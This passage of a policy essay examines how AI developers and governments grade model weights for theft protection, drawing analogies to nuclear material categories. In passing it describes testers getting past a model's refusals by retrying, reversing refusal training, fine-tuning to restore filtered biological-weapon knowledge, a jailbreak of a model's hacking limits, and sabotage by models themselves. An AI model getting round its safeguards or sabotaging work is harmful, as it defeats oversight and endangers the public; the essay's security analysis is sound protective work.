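So far this has happened only in part. In May 2025, Anthropic could still distinguish Opus 4 from Sonnet 4. In September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking, High for biology, and below High for improving AI. For improving AI, Astra solved 78.05% of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research, which was still under the cut-off.

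OpenAI also ruled out the Critical grade in biology, using four tests that Astra hadn't saturated. Most of them use unpublished experimental data, so the model can't have memorised the answers.

| What the model has to predict | Critical cut-off | Astra's best reported score |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered shells of a gene-therapy virus assemble | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 |
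| Which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Three of the scores are far below their cut-offs. The first is closer, at 88% of its cut-off, and a modest gain from elicitation could take Astra past it. GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same score, so the ability doesn't seem to be rising quickly. The cut-offs are less certain than the scores. OpenAI calls them preliminary and based them on expert judgement, including a survey of 14 outside specialists for three of the four tests. If the right cut-off for coronaviruses were 0.45, Astra would have reached it.

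Anthropic has had more trouble telling whether a model has crossed its capability threshold for AI research. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but said that ruling out a crossing with confidence was getting harder and depended on judgements more subjective than it would like. It had already committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every future leading model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that part of the safeguard no longer depended on a doubtful measurement.

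Companies could do the same with security by giving every new leading model a high level of protection and using tests mainly to decide when to lower it. Two broad grades would then be easier to defend than five narrow ones, because test error is likely to make it unclear which of two narrow grades a model near their boundary belongs in. This approach would overprotect some harmless models, and a company would need a strong result, such as the equivalent of a score below 35% in the earlier example, before relaxing its security.

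The approach works less well for persuading other companies and governments. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give it evidence to convince them to act, but it found that its uncertainty was a weak argument for action across the industry, even when it was enough to justify precautions within the company.

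## What else affects the harm from losing a set of weights

Two models with the same score on a test of a dangerous ability can differ in how much harm their theft would add. The US Energy Department addresses the same problem for plutonium with attractiveness levels, which rank metal above a weak solution because metal leaves a thief with less work to do. For model weights, the added harm also depends on what the thief could have obtained without stealing.

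### When an equally good model is free

A thief gains little by stealing a model if a better one is free to download. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that in October 2026 GLM-5.3, a free model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A criminal who can download GLM-5.3 has no reason to steal a closed model that is worse at hacking. Plutonium is different, because a thief who already has some can always use more.

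European rules take free models into account. The EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most powerful models, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, sets out one way to comply. A company that signs must specify which attackers it intends to keep out, based on its models' current and expected abilities. These must include insiders and outside criminals, with the criminals described as roughly ten experienced professionals who have several months and up to €1 million. That description closely matches RAND's third class of attacker, so the code's minimum is close to SL3. A company has to plan for foreign intelligence agencies only if it expects them to attack.

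The security commitment doesn't cover a model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights are public. The American Diffusion Rule had a similar exemption, based on training compute.

The number of exempt closed models depends on how far open-weight models trail the leaders. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that as of 3 December 2026, a closed model had first matched the best open-weight model's score 93 days earlier. Epoch AI put the average gap at four months between January and May. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a wider gap in hacking, at six to seven months in October. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the gap as time for defenders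 to prepare before anyone can run an equally capable model without safeguards.

The gap roughly measures the harm that a theft adds. If thieves published a leading model's weights on the day of its release, defenders would lose those months of preparation. They would lose more if the stolen model were still unreleased. Raschka notes that AI companies may reach a given score privately well before the public sees it.

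But the size of the gap depends on the test. AISI found the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro five months behind on short hacking tasks and more than seven months behind in a simulated attack on a company's network. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the same model about eight months behind on a broad set of benchmarks. A closed model released six months before V4-Pro would therefore be exempt by the first measure but not by the other two. Another open-weight model, Kimi K3, was only 95 days behind in general ability by Raschka's method, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest leading models at hacking.

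The code's exemption doesn't specify which abilities to compare. Suppose an open-weight model is better overall than a closed one, but its developer kept dangerous biology out of the training data. The closed model's developer could claim the exemption even though stealing that model would give a terrorist something new. The code uses a better comparison for companies that want to skip outside testing because a model is no riskier than an existing one. The model must not score higher than the existing one on any relevant benchmark, and the company must allow a margin for error. The security exemption would be much safer if it used the same comparison, applied separately to each danger.

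A broader objection is that the exemption lets the least careful publisher determine how much protection everyone else's models must have. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Every weaker closed model then loses its required protection. The exemption has no rule about who must have made the weights public, so a stolen model posted online might also count.

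The objection is weaker than it sounds, because publication causes the harm and guarding weaker models afterwards doesn't undo it. But the exemption could still do damage, because a company that stops guarding its exempt models may lose the staff and systems it needs to guard the next one. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods used to make them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note in their RAND study, and those methods may still be secret even if better models are public.

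### Versions, checkpoints and parts

A company usually has several versions of the same model, which may include a "helpful-only" version for testers that has no refusal training. Losing that version is only slightly worse than losing the public one. AISI reports that people who have a model's weights can often reverse its refusal training easily. When V4-Pro refused some of its hacking tasks, AISI's testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times.

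Both versions should therefore have the same grade, even if the company uses the helpful-only version just for testing. Under the European code, companies give outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They can do this through an API or on their own premises, so the weights never have to leave the company.

A thief who stole a checkpoint from halfway through a training run of 10^26 operations would need another 5 × 10^25 operations to finish it, which would cost about $35 million at the rental price that Heim and Koessler used. A state could afford that, but few criminal gangs could. The thief would also need suitable data and some idea of how the developer planned to continue. This remaining work is similar to the processing that plutonium oxide needs before it can go into a bomb.

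The name of a training stage is a poor guide to how much work is left. When reinforcement learning was only a small part of training, a checkpoint from the end of pre-training was almost a finished model. For a model like Grok 4, a checkpoint from that stage is only half finished. It may still be dangerous as it is, because abilities don't grow in proportion to compute. A company should test important checkpoints and also estimate what it would cost to finish them.

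Compression can make a copy more attractive to thieves. Companies often store each weight with less precision so that a model runs on fewer chips. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts the file to a quarter of its size, usually with only a small loss of ability. The compressed copy is quicker to steal and cheaper to run, so it should not get a lower grade just because it scores slightly lower.

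Some files are useless on their own. A model with half its layers missing produces nonsense, and an adapter (a small file of adjustments that specialises an existing model) does nothing without that model. But if the model is open-weight, a thief who steals the adapter can download the model too.

An encrypted copy is also useless without its key. Encryption is a security measure, like the lock and alarm that let some Energy Department sites lower the grade of heavy items. A company can treat the encrypted file as less attractive, and so give it a lower grade, only if it protects the key as strictly as it would have protected the weights.

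### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the nearest equivalent to diluting plutonium, but only if a thief can't easily put the knowledge back.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data, using a list of suspicious terms to flag documents and a small classifier to determine which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

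The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions meant to stand in for knowledge of biological weapons, but they were no worse than the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back, as a thief would, by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models that relied on existing safeguards added after training.

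That is a strong result against a cheap attack. By the usual formula, fine-tuning a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations:

6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^19

At Heim and Koessler's price, this would cost about $9. The same attack on a model with a trillion parameters would cost roughly $1,300. Collecting the roughly 225 million words of text would be harder than paying for the chips. But a state could afford a far larger attack than any in the experiment.

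The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. A more capable model would probably make better use of that information, so filtering may protect less as models improve. A narrow subject like biological weapons is also easier to filter out than hacking, because much of what a hacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

Later work on larger models is more encouraging. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model was only about as good at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, and filtering had a larger effect on larger models. These results measure how much knowledge the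 filter removed, but not how hard it would be for a thief to restore it.

Leaving dangerous data out of training doesn't always have a lasting effect. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied genetic-sequence models whose developers had left out data on dangerous viruses. They found that fine-tuning quickly restored the missing ability in some cases. The models may have learned enough from other organisms to regain it easily.

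Before a company lowers a model's grade because of filtering, it should try to restore the filtered knowledge with the budget of the attackers it expects.

### Weights together with methods and tools

Stolen weights are worth more to a thief who also has the developer's methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods "algorithmic insights", which include ways of designing models, preparing data, improving a trained model and running it efficiently. They define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, using the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. To protect its insights, a company first meets a suitable level for its weights and then adds further measures.

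Insights are harder to contain than weights, because a short conversation can give one away. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop with 20 experts and listed 44 ways to steal insights. Six of these were not in the weights study, including getting employees to talk, looking over someone's shoulder and exploiting what former staff know. The experts thought even amateurs could use several of the methods, because these depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

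The insight levels, like the levels for weights, don't specify what needs which level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave that to the company, but they list properties that could help it decide, including how easily an insight carries over to other kinds of model and how long it stays valuable. These two properties are close to attractiveness levels for ideas. The list also includes how many people need an insight and how easy it is to pass on, but these affect how hard the insight is to protect, not how much harm its loss would do.

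Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, while a stolen insight could improve every model the thief builds later, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a thief without those resources could sell the insight to someone who has them, so a company can't assume its secrets are harmless in the hands of a weak attacker.

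They suggest that if a company thinks attackers are more likely to target its weights than its insights, it might reasonably choose level 4 for the weights and level 2 for the insights. This split works if the weights and insights are useful separately. But the methods for improving a trained model are cheap to apply, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams could use them to strengthen models that anyone can download. If a secret method would make a downloadable model dangerous, level 2 is too low for that method, however well the company guards its own weights.

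Internal tools matter for a similar reason. OpenAI tested Astra's hacking ability with up to 64 helper agents. A thief who took only the weights might get less out of the model until they had built comparable software for running the agents. If they stole that software too, they would start with abilities close to those OpenAI measured.

### Whether roll-up has an equivalent

Roll-up has no equivalent for complete copies of a model, because a thief needs only one. Extra copies do make theft more likely, though. If each copy has an independent 2% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of losing at least one of twenty is about 33%:

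1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33

This is a reason to keep fewer copies and know where they all are, but not to give the model a higher grade. The European code's measures for unreleased weights accordingly include an internal register of every device and location where the company stores them.

Roll-up has an equivalent for different kinds of pieces. An encrypted weight file and its key are each useless to a thief alone, but together they give the thief the complete model. A partly trained checkpoint is more dangerous if the thief also has the instructions for finishing its training, and a model trained on filtered data is more dangerous if the thief also has the text that the developer removed. No fixed conversion factor would work for these combinations, because the harm from losing one piece depends on which others the thief has.

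A nuclear site also adds up only what it holds, whereas an AI company has to consider what is already public, because its adapter may be the only piece that a thief can't download. The Energy Department's burden of proof would still work well. A company would assume that someone who could steal one piece could get the others too, unless it could show otherwise. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation the main principle of insight security, so that fewer people know a whole method and fewer computers hold it. This gives a company a way to show that its pieces are separate.

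### Five items at an imaginary developer

This example, with an invented company, items and scores, shows how these features could change a ranking. The company is grading for one harm, help with biological weapons, and the best open-weight model scores 65% on the company's biology test.

| Item | Biology score | Rank by score | What changes the harm | Rank by added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model, helpful-only version | 80% | 1 | Ready to use, and better than any free model | 1 |
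| Last year's model | 60% | 2 | A free model is better at every dangerous task | 5 |
| Next model, half trained | 55% | 3 | Finishing it would cost $35 million, and the instructions are on the same system | 3 |
| Customer-service model with filtered training data | 30% | 4 | The company spent $100,000 trying to restore the knowledge and failed | 4 |
| Virology adapter for the open-weight model | None alone | Unranked | Raises the free model's score from 65% to 75% | 2 |

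Last year's model drops from second place to last, because stealing it would give a weapon-maker only what is already freely available. The adapter has no score of its own, but it rises to second place because it is tiny and anyone who can run the open-weight model can use it.

The half-trained model is the hardest to rank. It scores below the free model, so its present abilities would give a thief nothing new. But a state could finish training it and get a better model than the company's current one. If the company is grading for theft by states, the half-trained model could belong at the top. If the concern is a criminal gang, it could rank below the filtered model, since the gang probably couldn't pay to finish the training.

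The company could lower the half-trained model's grade by moving the instructions to a separate system run by different staff. As with nuclear roll-up, the lower grade would be justified only if the company could show that someone who broke into one system couldn't reach the other. Even then, a state's engineers might be able to finish the training without the instructions.

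## Who assigns the category, and how it changes

The invented company in the last example graded its own models and would also have paid for the security that a high grade required. The U.S. Department of Energy splits those roles for plutonium. Under its 2023 order on nuclear accounting, the contractor that runs a site measures the material and looks up its category in a published table. A federal official has to approve any change of category and makes the final decision when people disagree about an attractiveness level. The order makes this official responsible for accepting the risk, so the contractor can't save money by quietly downgrading its own material.

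Other rules stop people from checking their own work. The accounting staff at Category I and II sites are independent of operations, and nobody at any site may have sole authority to audit information they are responsible for. A site that wants an exemption from a security rule must support the request with an analysis and consult the department's security office, which has 30 business days to reply. The site can use the exemption only after recording it in a central database. At least once every 12 months, each Category I or II site tests its accountants, guards and physical defences in a single scenario with clear pass/fail criteria.

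The official isn't fully independent, because the department owns the material, hires the contractor and employs the official. When secure storage was running short in the 1990s, the department's own reviewers moved several materials to lower levels. But the table limits the effect of such pressure. To move three kilograms of plutonium metal into Category II, someone would have to show that it isn't level B material.

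### Companies that grade themselves

An AI developer writes its own thresholds, runs the tests, assigns the grade and pays for the protection. Under Anthropic's policy of May 2025, staff wrote a report on a model's abilities. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decided whether the model was far enough below the threshold. They also decided whether the company's security met the required standard. If they chose to release the model, they had to share the decision with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on changes to the policy.

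The current version, 3.4, keeps most of this structure.

| Task | Energy Department site | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Write the categories | The department | The chief executive and scaling officer propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the trust |
| Measure | The site's contractor | Anthropic's staff, sometimes with outside testers |
| Decide a disputed grade | A federal official | The chief executive and scaling officer |
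| Check each year | Whether the protections work in a realistic test | Whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, according to an outside reviewer |

The outside reviewer could find that Anthropic had followed every step and still miss a wrong grade, because the review doesn't cover the substance of the decisions.

Companies that grade their own models sometimes choose the higher grade. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protection without proof that the model needed it, and OpenAI put Astra in its own top category. But a company that writes its own standard can also change it, and outsiders may not be able to tell why.

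### An edit eight days before activation

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote in its policy so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. On 22 May it announced that ASL-3 was in force for Claude Opus 4, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*.

Anthropic describes the edit as a minor revision in its log of policy changes. The footnote defines a sophisticated insider as anyone, regardless of hacking skill, who has standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. How much the edit matters depends on how many people it excluded, but Anthropic hasn't published the number of employees who fit the definition.

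Anthropic argued that jailbreaks were likelier than theft. It also said that the danger from models that can do the work of a junior AI researcher came mostly from sabotage by the models themselves and generally didn't depend on theft. This fits badly with the rest of the policy, which required the ASL-3 security standard, a standard against theft, for those same models.

The exclusion may also weaken protection against attackers whom the standard still covers, such as organised criminals. A gang could take over an engineer's computer and log in as them without recruiting them, so a system that can't stop the engineer may not stop the gang either. Some of Anthropic's new controls, such as requiring two people to authorise sensitive actions, should work against both, so the exclusion's practical effect could be small.

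The timing is harder to explain. Anthropic may have met the older standard and decided that it cost too much to maintain, or it may have found shortly before the release that it couldn't meet the standard. The public documents fit either account. Outsiders could question the edit only because Anthropic published it with the changes marked. At an Energy Department site, though, a contractor that wanted to drop a class of thief from its security plan would have to persuade someone outside the company.

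Anthropic had already loosened the policy in March 2025, when it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it had models at the current one. It therefore activated ASL-3 without having published what ASL-4 security would involve, although it had to rule out that Opus 4 needed that security.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the most dangerous models would need ASL-4 security, meant to stop states from stealing the weights. Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced the preset levels for future models with a call for developers to make a strong argument that their models were safe. It also moved security against states from Anthropic's own commitments to its recommendations for the industry.

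Anthropic says its old policy pushed it to build ASL-3 protections, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. But it had also hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time models reached the higher levels, and American policy instead moved towards competitiveness and growth. Test results were also ambiguous, and RAND thought SL5 wasn't yet possible, so Anthropic doubted it could keep its promises alone. It considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they would be easy to meet, but thought that would defeat the purpose of the policy.

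Williams and Freund give the most detailed outside assessment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI. Their first reaction was negative, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. They became more positive after a closer look, partly because the old commitment had always been conditional. A footnote had let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

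They say the change reversed Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to begin with strong protections and could lower them if others didn't match them. It now begins with weaker protections and will strengthen them if others do, or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, so the rewrite weakened only what it promised for future models. That is still a serious loss of protection against theft, because states will most want to steal those future models.

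Williams and Freund also report a justification for the rewrite. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could trigger very expensive security or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. The new policy weakens that reason by requiring less after a declaration. The Energy Department addresses the same problem by giving the decision to someone who doesn't pay for the guards. Anthropic's change makes honest grading more likely, but it also makes the grade less useful.

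Anthropic has replaced the old commitments with a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report published every three to six months. Williams and Freund value both, especially because the reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. But they point out that Anthropic still sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to leave out, and will "effectively be grading its own homework". They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the reports.

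Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has removed information that a reasonable outside researcher would need. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so the decision a reviewer might challenge also determines whether a review is required. Anthropic partly fixed this in April 2026 by allowing the trust to request an outside review at any time and requiring the trust to approve the reviewers. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies for their income.

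The board and the trust must also approve a risk report if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests heavily on competitors being just as dangerous. Requiring their approval here is sensible, because a company can almost always argue that others are doing the same thing.

### Two models under export controls

The US government itself graded two models on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) explains that the order stretched laws about transferring sensitive technology to cover merely using a model. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers but kept Claude Opus 4.8 and its other models available.

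The government published no criteria. Anthropic said the concern was a possible way to bypass Fable 5's limits on tasks such as finding software flaws. It called the problem narrow and said it hadn't received detailed written support for the government's position. According to the legal website Just Security, it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic. Some people suspected a link to an earlier dispute, in which the Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk.

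A jailbreak may justify restricting customers, but it is a poor reason to regrade the weights, because someone who steals them doesn't need a jailbreak. Finding a jailbreak is like finding a broken lock on a plutonium vault, which makes the plutonium easier to reach but doesn't change what it is.

The Commerce Department also had no category for the models. Export law works largely from a list of controlled items, and according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the entry for model weights would have come from the Diffusion Rule, which the administration had rescinded. Commerce seems instead to have relied on the principle that showing controlled technology to a foreigner counts as exporting it. Another company with a similar model therefore could not look up whether its own model would be next.

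About two weeks later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the order. He wrote in a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff no longer needed a licence. On 30 June, after a review, the department lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

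The controls lasted 18 days. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile. Moving quickly had some value, since American regulators have taken decades to reconsider the grade of HALEU. But the government never published its reasons for the original order, so outsiders can't tell whether the models' safeguards had improved, the danger had turned out to be smaller than first thought, or the politics had changed.

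### A secret threshold

The export controls came ten days after President Trump signed a much less restrictive executive order. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that he had first delayed an order on voluntary reporting, saying it might threaten America's lead over China, and then issued a slimmer version that ruled out mandatory licensing.

The order invites companies to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they share it with trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The arrangement applies to "covered frontier models", and Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains that a classified benchmarking process determines which models are covered.

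The administration finished the framework in August but didn't publish it, and was still refusing to release details in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes a definition of covered models as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

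That definition depends on what "today" means. If it means a fixed date in 2026, the class will grow until it includes ordinary models. If it means whenever the definition is applied, dangerous models will drop out of the class as technology advances, just as they would under Hooker's percentile threshold.

One argument for secrecy is that a public test of hacking ability could help a developer train a model to score just below the cut-off. In nuclear security, the details of the design basis threat are classified but the table of categories is public, so operators can find out their duties without learning exactly which attack the government fears. Classifying the threshold for models hides what operators most need to know in advance.

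The Center for American Progress argues that the framework and the export controls together amount to licensing, whatever the order says. OpenAI's experience supports this. On 26 June it confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products overnight, so it may not have regarded the government's request as optional.

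### Auditors, bills and defence contracts

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, includes hiring outside auditors. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to do so by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the auditors have to check.

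Whether this improves the grading of weights depends on those standards. An auditor who checks only that a company follows its own policy would repeat Anthropic's yearly procedural review. To do more, the auditor would need authority to rerun tests and disagree with the result. An auditor that the company pays and can replace also has a reason not to disagree too often.

Congress is considering stronger arrangements, though none is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Approval at that stage is late for preventing theft, because the weights may already have existed for months. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators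 inside the companies, where they could see a model's abilities during development.

Anthropic circulated a bill of its own and, after the text leaked, said it would revise it. Under the leaked bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). This puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas the roll-up rule puts it on Energy Department sites.

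The American law closest to a graded approach for weights is about military purchasing. Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026 requires the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI systems it buys, including their weights. Protection must be stronger where theft or tampering would pose a greater risk to national security. The department therefore has to decide which systems need the most protection, and it can enforce its decisions through contracts. The framework doesn't cover models the department doesn't buy, though their theft could be just as dangerous.

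### When the same file deserves a higher grade

Better elicitation, new tools or new discoveries can make a model more dangerous after its release, so its grade may have to rise even though the weights haven't changed.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required regular reassessments. It also made some allowance for the possibility of someone stealing a model in the months after testing and then improving it, though Anthropic acknowledged that this effect was very difficult to estimate.

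Risk reports now provide a more regular occasion for regrading, because they cover every model that Anthropic offers to the public, including older ones. But a retired model can fall outside the reports even though its weights are still in storage, and a new technique could make those weights worth stealing. Energy Department sites, by contrast, keep nuclear material in their accounts until they have transferred or disposed of it. Before protection at a site can end, the federal official must verify that all the accountable material is gone and that only waste or residue at the lowest attractiveness level remains. The equivalent for a retired model would be proof that the company had deleted every copy.

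A higher grade also takes time to put into effect, because the company has to find each copy, including those on a cloud provider's machines, and move it behind stronger protection. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could use temporary measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network, and would delete the weights if nothing else was adequate. To avoid adding to the delay, a company should be able to raise a grade without waiting for an outsider to agree.

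### Who should be able to lower it

A grade can also be too high. Tests may show that a model is weaker than its developer feared, or another company may publish a model that is better at every dangerous task. The developer will usually notice first because it is paying for the extra security, but it also has the most to gain from wrongly concluding that the grade is too high.

Some invented figures show why a second opinion is worth waiting for. Suppose strong protection for an older model costs an extra $1 million a month, and removing it raises the chance of theft by one percentage point a month. If theft of a model that really is dangerous would do $100 billion of damage, lowering its grade a month too early has an expected cost of:

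1% × $100 billion = $1 billion

A one-month review that would catch a mistaken downgrade is worth its $1 million cost even if only one downgrade in a thousand is mistaken. The review is worth less for a model whose theft would do less damage, which is a reason to make reviews quick for lower grades.

The reviewer should be someone who doesn't save money when a model gets a lower grade and can test the model without its safeguards. Anthropic's rules for choosing outside reviewers would be a reasonable start, but the company acknowledges that no well-established organisations do this work. Government testers such as CAISI and the UK's AISI have relevant experience. But governments aren't neutral either. A government may want a low grade for a model its army uses, or a high one for a model made by a company it is in a dispute with.

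An official who can lower a grade should have to apply published criteria, give reasons and decide by a deadline, and the company should be able to appeal. Some of the evidence may have to stay secret, as it does in nuclear licensing, but the decision can be published, which would show other developers what was enough to get a grade lowered.

When a developer asks to lower a model's category because an equally capable model has become public, the reviewer should also check that the public model is likely to stay available. If the public model's developer withdraws it after a few days and few people have downloaded it, stealing the closed model could again give a thief something that was otherwise hard to get.
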